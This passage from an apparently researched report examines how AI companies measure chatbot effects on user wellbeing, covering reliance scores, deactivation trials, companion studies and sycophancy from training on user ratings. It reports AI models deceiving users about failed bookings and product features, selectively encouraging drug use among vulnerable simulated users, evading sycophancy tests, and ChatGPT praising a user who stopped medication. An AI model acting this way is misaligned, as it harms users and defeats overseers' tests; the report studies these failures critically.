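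OpenAI may have private minimums for its wellbeing scores, and the models that got worse may have cleared them. An outsider can't distinguish very low minimums from none at all. The August launch shows that a statistically significant decline in the self-harm score isn't enough to stop a release when other evidence looks better. None of the launches described here provides an example of the first test, that a wellbeing score changed a decision even though the change reduced engagement. OpenAI does better than Meta did on the third test, because it published several of these declines on the day it launched the models.

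A fixed minimum might not work well, since OpenAI keeps changing the test. A 60% minimum for emotional reliance would have blocked the August 2025 model under October's scoring and passed it under November's. A better rule would compare each new model with the one it replaces on the same conversations, using a margin like Spotify's. OpenAI would need a much larger test to do this for emotional reliance, and it would still have to watch for small declines that add up.

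### Comparisons with other companies

Readers can't compare OpenAI's scores directly with those of its competitors, because each company chooses the policy, conversations and grader used to score its own assistant. Some companies measure different things altogether. Anthropic, for instance, has built classifiers that search real conversations for signs that Claude is weakening a user's judgement.

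In August 2026, Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, ran the same test on 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. The test used over 50,000 conversations with simulated people who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as requests for stories or roleplay about suicide. This is useful support for OpenAI's claim to have improved, because Transluce doesn't sell a chatbot and ran its own test.

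Transluce depended on the companies for some of its access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how users seek support, which it used to make the conversations more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also helped it study how their consumer apps differ from the developer versions that most outside researchers test. These differences matter particularly for emotional reliance because people become attached to the app, with whatever memory and personality the company has given it.

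A shared test could make companies' own scores comparable. In September 2026 OpenAI released one that anyone can use, built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, while the new one also covers ordinary stress and difficult relationships. The safety report for OpenAI's next update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes the test alongside the simulated conversations. However, companies can also train on the test, and OpenAI decided what counts as a good answer.

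OpenAI reports on sycophancy less regularly in its cards. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after the update it had to withdraw, it listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. Its cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 have sections on deception or other misaligned behaviour but none on sycophancy. The company may still test for it privately. The omission matters for emotional reliance because flattery is one reason people might prefer an assistant to their friends, and a reply can flatter someone without encouraging them to give up a relationship.

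### What a perfect score would leave out

In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it wants to add to what other people give them, and explains what human company can offer. It adds that it is available at any time, then asks why conversations with it feel easier. The reply is kind and sensible, but it also gives the user a reason to send another message.

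A grader that checks replies one at a time could pass every reply in a year of nightly conversations while the user saw less and less of their friends. A company could also add a more human voice or more frequent notifications, either of which might increase attachment, without changing the score, as long as the text of the replies stayed the same.

OpenAI has begun to look beyond single conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, it tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, though it reported this for self-harm and violence rather than emotional reliance. Its other tests used simulated users to examine longer exchanges, but only research on real users can show whether better replies improve their work, sleep or friendships.

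## Whether the scores track what happens to users

Several research groups have studied assistant users through surveys, usage logs and experiments. The closest to a direct test is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which ended months before OpenAI published its first reliance scores.

### Kinder replies and slightly worse outcomes

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 American adults who used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text chat, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also varied the topics. Some people got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.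 Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

Fang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers on ChatGPT's replies, and the text version looked best. About 47% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It reminded users of the value of human connection more often than either voice. It ignored users' boundaries in 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the engaging voice.

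A company choosing by those scores would have picked text, even though people who typed ended the month slightly lonelier and slightly more dependent on the chatbot than people who spoke to it for the same amount of time. For the engaging voice, the regression coefficients relative to text were −0.11 for dependence (on a 1 to 5 scale) and −0.03 for loneliness (on a 1 to 4 scale).

Comparing people who spent the same amount of time is a problem because the voices themselves led people to stay longer. Users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, and may have been more prone to dependence anyway. The classifiers also differ from OpenAI's current graders. The trial shows that a ranking by replies and a ranking by outcomes can be opposite, but for these reasons it doesn't prove that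 caring replies make people dependent.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that only 39% of the 2,539 people who joined the trial finished it, for a payment of $100. Four of the trial's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

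### How much people use an assistant

People who spent more time with ChatGPT during the trial ended it lonelier, saw less of other people, and reported more compulsive use. Emotional dependence rose most steeply with use, with a coefficient of 0.10 compared with 0.03 for loneliness. When Phang and colleagues split participants into ten groups by total use, the groups that used ChatGPT most had statistically significant drops in socialising and increases in dependence.

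The trial doesn't establish that long use does harm, because the researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to it more and become lonelier because of the breakup. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't account for a later event like this. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed an early rise.

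The trial's "heavy" users also spent quite little time on ChatGPT. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial offers almost no evidence about someone who talks to an assistant for four hours every night.

In November 2024, OpenAI surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice feature, comparing a random sample with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. Power users were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey was a pop-up that people could ignore, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

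Phang and colleagues ran classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 power users. Most rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, while a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Selecting people by time spent therefore finds mostly people who aren't emotionally involved. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, MIT Media Lab's joint summary of the research, warns that averages across the platform may hide effects on such a small group.

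The classifiers also gave opposite results on the platform and in the trial. On the platform, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where researchers assigned participants to voice or text, the signs were more common in text. One likely reason is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. A product team with only the platform data could easily have concluded that the voice feature itself made conversations more emotional.

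Anthropic found hardly any link between time spent on Claude and users' wellbeing. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), it asked 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 to rate their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, then compared their answers with its usage records. None of the four had a clear correlation with time on Claude's chat app, days of use or number of conversations, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the 47-page report.

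The heaviest 5% and 1% of users didn't score significantly lower either, but those groups contained at most about 110 and 22 people. With 22 people, a gap of less than about 0.4 standard deviations would usually not be statistically significant. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, heavier users reported slightly higher life satisfaction. Anthropic points out that income could explain this, since well-paid people may both use the tool more and be happier.

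More time spent was associated with worse outcomes in the ChatGPT trial, no difference in outcomes on Claude's chat app, and slightly better outcomes on Claude Code. A company would mostly flag programmers if it treated long use as a warning sign, and would count lonely people as satisfied if it treated long use as a sign of satisfaction.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid people to stop using AI so that differences between those who choose to use it and those who don't wouldn't distort the results. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

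These were practical users. Some 84% said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, the fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group:

| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days off (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
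| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 |

Time spent working didn't change significantly. When asked what had changed, 42% of the fourteen-day group described better social interactions, about as many described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking an AI assistant.

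Scores of individual answers can't easily show when a chatbot replaces contact with other people. If someone asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe and gets a good one, a grader has no reason to mark it down, even though the user might otherwise have called their mother. OpenAI's reliance test consists of conversations that already show signs of attachment, so it would never include this one.

However, the p-value for loneliness (0.028) implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the real effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. Of the three main outcomes, only loneliness improved significantly, while emotional state and general psychological wellbeing did not. An experiment with 625 people could easily fail to detect an effect on emotional state as small as the one from six weeks off Facebook.

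Expectations could also have affected people's answers, as Meta argued about its own deactivation study. But they seem less likely to explain why the fourteen-day group reported seeing more people, or why the gap in daily interactions widened as the fortnight went on. (Those figures are self-reported too.)

By the final survey, 14% of the fourteen-day group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out. Uneven dropout can create a difference between groups by itself, though the result was similar when Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for it. They also accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too attached to do so.

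Stanford, the US National Science Foundation and a grant from OpenAI helped pay for the study. OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The result is awkward for a company that sells an assistant, so there is little reason to suspect bias in OpenAI's favour.

Daily time spent was again a poor guide. People who used AI for longer each day benefited no more from stopping than lighter users did, but people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more than those with newer ones. Perhaps asking an assistant becomes a habit that gradually replaces asking people. A company that looked for risk in long sessions would miss someone who had asked three quick questions a day for two years.

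The MIT trial also gives some reason to look at practical use. Dependence rose more steeply with time among people given non-personal prompts than among those who chose their own topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and lose confidence in their own, but didn't test this.

### Deliberate use and a sense of capability

In its study, Anthropic proposes a different measure, intentionality, which is how far people use AI deliberately and feel in control of their use. In March, 86% of respondents said using AI was a considered choice and 76% said they could control how much they used it, while 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit rather than need.

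People with higher intentionality scores rated themselves better on all four measures of wellbeing, but the correlations were modest: 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Intentionality could account for 13% of the differences between people in self-knowledge and 3% in life satisfaction (the squares of the correlations).

Part of the link may arise because the questions overlap. Someone who says they rely on their own judgement will probably also say that using AI was their own considered choice. Two answers from the same survey also tend to correlate more strongly than a survey answer and a log, and time spent was taken from logs, so the comparison favoured intentionality. When Anthropic adjusted for people who rate everything highly, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened.

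The direction of causation is also unclear. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reported that how people use AI influences their wellbeing more than time spent does. Anthropic claimed only that how people use AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing. Causation could run the other way, since a person with close friends may have less reason to open Claude out of habit.

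In September, Anthropic surveyed 624 of the same people again. Their average intentionality score hadn't changed significantly, but they agreed less with two of the statements it combines, that using AI was a considered choice and that they could control how much they used it. A company that published only the combined score would have hidden the decline on those two statements, which matter most for dependence.

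Capability was the only one of the four wellbeing measures to change significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among 18-to-24-year-olds it fell by 0.27. Among young people, 25% said that at least one skill had got worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over. The skills people felt they were losing included coding, writing, close reading and independent thinking.

The drop in how competent people felt may have nothing to do with AI. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make them feel less capable, and changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the drop. Anthropic had no comparison group of non-users and didn't test anyone's skills. The follow-up also covered only 28% of the original group, so its results could be too positive if people who had become disillusioned with Claude were less likely to reply. But the drop is consistent with a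 result from the deactivation experiment. Two weeks after that experiment ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent than the others.

Self-ratings may understate any loss of skill. In interviews with 535 users, those who had handed a skill over to AI, or felt one slipping, didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than the other interviewees did. Anthropic suggests that people may have started to count what AI can do as part of what they can do. That might be reasonable for a programmer who will always have an assistant, but it is a problem for a student who has to sit an exam without one. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases with a survey about feeling capable.

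The study also includes a small check on answer scores. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations with Claude and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies, 虎嗅网 reports. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, and Anthropic attributes part of the drop to its own work. None of the four wellbeing measures improved over the same months. Sycophancy was already uncommon, so reducing it might help a few people a lot without affecting the average. But a company couldn't cite the lower rate as evidence that its users were better off.

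Anthropic's researchers designed, ran and reported the study. The company deserves credit for publishing the fall in capability. Intentionality is still a convenient measure for Anthropic, because a user can score highly on it while using Claude all day.

### Companion-style assistants

Some assistants go further and present themselves as friends or partners. The strongest trial of this style, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted an open model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and shared personal details, while the cooler ones were formal and distant.

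The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to the model only once that month. Completion rates were high, at 89% and 87%. On 100-point scales, the warmer versions differed from the cooler ones as follows:

| | Effect of a warmer model (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
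| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |

People initially found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. People also felt less understood as the month went on. But their sadness at parting grew, and it grew faster with the warmer versions, which also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. Four weeks of daily use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

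This result counts against using engagement as a proxy for wellbeing. A company that counted return visits would probably have rated the warmer versions a success, since people wanted more of them. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so the company also wouldn't have found the most attachment by looking at the most extreme personality.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's personality did. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with politics, three times the effect of a warmer model. In the MIT trial, personal prompts slightly lowered dependence, but the two results are hard to compare directly. The MIT trial compared personal prompts with topics people chose for themselves, and it measured distress and need, whereas Kirk and colleagues' reliance scale also counts acting on the model's advice. Two companies' metrics could likewise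 use the same word for quite different things.

Other trials have found different effects, partly because they compare companions with different things. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion did better than students without the app. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The review also cites evidence that a companion relieves loneliness more than watching YouTube does. A companion may well help people who would otherwise have spent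 the evening alone but harm those who would have called a friend.

Four weeks may be too short to see the second effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But users chose whether to continue, so some may have kept their companions because their social lives had already shrunk. The result also depends on how well the statistical correction for dropout worked, since 63% of the original group was missing from the second survey.

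### Measuring users directly

A company could add thousands of ordinary questions to its reliance tests and still miss what Zhao and colleagues found, because the individual replies were fine. It has to ask users about life outside the conversation: how lonely they are, how many people they saw this week, and what they can still do unaided. It should test skills by giving users a task to do without AI, because they may count the assistant's abilities as their own when they rate themselves.

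Such research is cheap for an AI company. At the rates in the deactivation experiment, paying all 625 participants would have cost about $40,000 at most. A company would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 standard deviation change in loneliness from a single comparison at the end of the study. Paying both groups at the same rates would cost roughly $200,000, before allowing for dropout.

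A deactivation experiment measures the whole product, so a team can't use it to decide which launch to block. But a company could take the changes most likely to matter and test each on volunteers for several months. For example, it could give half of them a version that sometimes suggests asking a colleague or a friend, then count how often each group sees other people. Zhao and colleagues recommend designing assistants to support contact between people, and this trial would show whether such a design works and how much it reduces use of the assistant.

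Recruiting the right volunteers would be harder, because the people it is most important for a reliance metric to cover may refuse to give up an assistant for $40 a week. A company would have to offer them more, or study them without asking them to stop using it.

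## What user ratings do when models are trained on them

ChatGPT and Claude both let users give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Companies can use these ratings to measure a model or to train the next one. If they train on the ratings, what some users approve of can change how the assistant treats everyone. This training changes the assistant's answers directly. The effect on a feed is less direct, since publishers had to notice that Facebook's formula rewarded angry comments and then write angrier posts.

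### From a thumbs-up to a change in character

OpenAI says it trains the models in ChatGPT by starting with a model that has learned from a large body of text, teaching it to imitate good answers, and then using reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

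User ratings can enter training through a preference model, which learns from past ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. The preference model can then score millions of new answers that no user sees.

The result depends heavily on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w)Q + wL

where Q is a score for quality, L is a score for how much users like the answer, and w is the weight on liking. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for liking, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins as long as w is below 0.4. A team that raises w from 0.35 to 0.45 will end up with a flatterer, even if it only wanted the model to listen to users a bit more.

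Training can also turn a mild preference among users into a strong habit in the model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their rewards. If users prefer flattery to frankness 55% of the time, a standard preference model gives flattery a higher reward than frankness, by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.05, a model that used to flatter in 10% of cases would then flatter in 86%, so the 45% of users who preferred frankness would mostly get flattery too.

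### Whether people prefer flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often assistants flatter people and how people respond. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that the poster did in each of these cases, but eleven leading models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

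Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight turns. A randomly assigned group got a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do, while the others got a less sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, the first group ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more, were more inclined to use it again, and rated the quality of its answers 9% higher.

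Some people in the live conversations may have been in the right, so greater conviction isn't always a mistake. Cheng and colleagues' other two experiments avoid this problem because participants imagined themselves as the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. But all three experiments measured what people intended to do after one exchange, not whether they later apologised.

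Making the answers sound more machine-like didn't significantly change people's judgements, and neither did telling them that the advice came from an AI rather than a person. A company therefore can't rely on a more machine-like tone or an AI label to fix the problem.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model was well behaved at first but learned harmful habits within a few rounds. When a booking failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted it to.

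In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest. A company would struggle to see this in its averages. If encouragement raised approval among those users from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones.

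The researchers wrote hints of gullibility into the vulnerable users' backgrounds, which made those users easier to recognise than they would be in practice. Language models played the users, in situations the researchers chose because they expected trouble. The experiment is good evidence that training on user approval can teach a model to target vulnerable users for manipulation, but it can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

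### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

A milder version of the problem reached ChatGPT in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the episode for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By that spring, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers made many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

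HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The goal that was easy to measure crowded out the one that was harder to measure, as the multitask model would predict. OpenAI hasn't published the weights on the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how large a change it took to weaken the primary one.

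The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this because it mainly measured whether users liked the model, and a version trained partly on their approval was likely to do well.

A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH felt off to the team, and that it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The difference matters for Lange's distinction between incompetence and disloyalty, because a company that knows its ratings reward flattery has less excuse for trusting them.

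OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

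Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled back only one version, to a model from late March known as GG. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. But GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and a collection of cases can't show how often sycophancy contributed.

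OpenAI withdrew HH even though it had increased daily returns in the company's own testing. That decision comes close to passing the first test of a metric that resists capture. But public complaints and early signals from users prompted it, and OpenAI had no wellbeing metric in place to force it.

OpenAI made a long list of promises afterwards. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and commits the company to giving long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. In its fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said it would:

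- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good
- give more weight to staff who try out the model by hand
- let volunteers test some updates before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

These promises address the failure fairly well, especially the promise to overrule a good A/B test result. However, the Georgetown brief, which reviewed the promises in July 2025, found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them.

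### How users rated disempowering conversations with Claude

OpenAI's mistake might have been a single badly weighted update, but a study of Claude suggests that the underlying problem, users approving of answers that may not serve them, is more common. The study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

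They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The classifier graded each conversation on each of these from none to severe. The table combines the criteria with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude leaves a small error uncorrected (1 in 60) | Claude validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
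| Value judgements | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values (1 in 70) | Claude becomes a judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically hands over moral judgement (1 in 2,100) |
| Actions | The user asks for direction on small decisions (1 in 47) | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user delegates many decisions in different parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

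Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risk on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The classifier came within one grade of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but on a four-grade scale random guesses would come that close 62.5% of the time if all grades were equally common. The classifier could often confuse moderate with severe and still look accurate on this measure.

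The potential for harm also doesn't always lead to harm. Someone who asks Claude to draft a message to an ex-partner may send it and be glad they did. The researchers found signs that people had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following Claude's advice won't return to say so.

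Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Approval was above average in each group with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern held across subject areas, so low ratings for broken code don't fully explain it.

Approval fell well below average when the conversation contained signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements against their own values, partly because expressions of regret counted as signs. But people who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, still rated their conversations above average. This may be because they were less likely to discover the mistake. Someone who sends a bad message may find out within the hour, but someone who believes in a conspiracy against them may take every later event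 as proof.

The comparison has other limits. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The raters had often asked Claude directly what to do or whether they were wrong, so they may have approved just because they got an answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Either way, a company that trained on these ratings could teach its model to give more answers of this kind.

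The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models had learned the same bias. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, kept the 360 that did so most reliably, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to select the top-rated answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. If the model were biased towards disempowerment, the share of top-rated answers that were disempowering would rise as the sets grew, but it hardly changed.

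That result is better than the raw ratings would suggest. Anthropic had trained this preference model to value helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset users' liking for answers that lacked those qualities. But a neutral preference model doesn't correct the behaviour either. The program that judged the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a real preference in one direction. Choosing the best of 32 answers also optimizes less strongly than full training, which can turn a slight bias into a regular behaviour.

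Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Both can be true, because people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and complaints about basic mistakes may have taken up less of the sample as Claude made fewer of them. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of the increase, but they published it along with their classifier instructions, which other companies could use on their own conversations.

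### Asking users later

Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training's narrow focus on what people prefer in the moment. One remedy is to collect ratings after people have seen how things turned out.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models that advised simulated customers. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, so the assistant can raise it by making the customer too optimistic. A rating given after the outcome is hard to raise this way.

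In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. A model trained on immediate ratings falsely told the customer that two of them did. Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit to customers as −1 for a purchase that didn't meet their requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average real benefit fell below zero.

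Waiting for real outcomes would slow training down, so Liang and colleagues had another language model simulate what happened after each purchase and then collected the rating. With this method, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the assistant's claims can't influence it. People in an online study also made better choices with the resulting model and were more satisfied.

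This is the best evidence here that a change in training can fix the problem, but shopping is an easy case because a buyer soon learns whether a television has 8K. Someone who has gradually stopped calling friends may never connect this with using an assistant, and the people in the Claude study who acted on false beliefs were still happy with the advice. Delayed ratings should therefore work best for mistakes that users eventually discover.

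### Training for outcomes that take months

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose going further and training at least one widely available version of each assistant for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and could choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, thinks problems through with them, or challenges them as a coach would. When the assistant disagreed, it would explain why, and users could overrule it.

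Anderson and colleagues suggest three sources of reward that differ greatly in cost. The cheapest is to score each answer for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging users to consider another person's perspective. A more expensive option is to train a model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. The most expensive is to follow people for weeks and reward whole conversations that lead to less regret or greater clarity.

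The version that relies on habits has the same weakness as OpenAI's reliance score, because someone must still show that the habits improve users' lives. The version that relies on surveys makes it hard to tell how much each conversation contributed, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose a user has 60 conversations in a month, and together they explain 1% of the variation in how users feel at the end, in equal shares. Each conversation then explains 1/6,000 of the variation, and detecting its effect would take about 47,000 users. A large company has enough users for that, but it would have to link intimate conversations to surveys about people's lives, which many users would reasonably refuse.

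Comparing whole versions of a model, as in a holdout, would be easier because the effects of slightly more flattery can add up over all 60 conversations. The company could then use the result to set the weight on user approval, without tracing every change in someone's life to a particular answer. Denton and colleagues make a related complaint that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after development and rarely influences training.

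If the coach is opt-in, the people who most want reassurance may be the least likely to choose it. Only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's optional break reminders. Making the coach the default would reach them, but would impose the company's idea of wellbeing on people who hadn't asked for it. Anderson and colleagues prefer to let users choose, though they acknowledge that even the labels on the options can steer people. They present no trial of their proposal, so it is unknown whether people would keep using such an assistant.

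### Sycophancy tests that can stop a release

A release test is the least ambitious remedy and the easiest to adopt. The company would refuse to launch a model that flatters people more than the one it would replace. This test would probably have caught HH, whose flattery was obvious within a weekend.

A release test could still miss subtler behaviour. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests than before training, and sometimes scored better. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but removed little of the bad behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to more subtle manipulation. A useful release test therefore needs to cover vulnerable users and long conversations, and the company should keep its test cases out of training.

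Developers can make models less sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Claude also gave fewer sycophantic replies during 2026. But Anthropic says reducing sycophancy isn't enough, because people can hand over their judgement to an assistant that doesn't flatter them.

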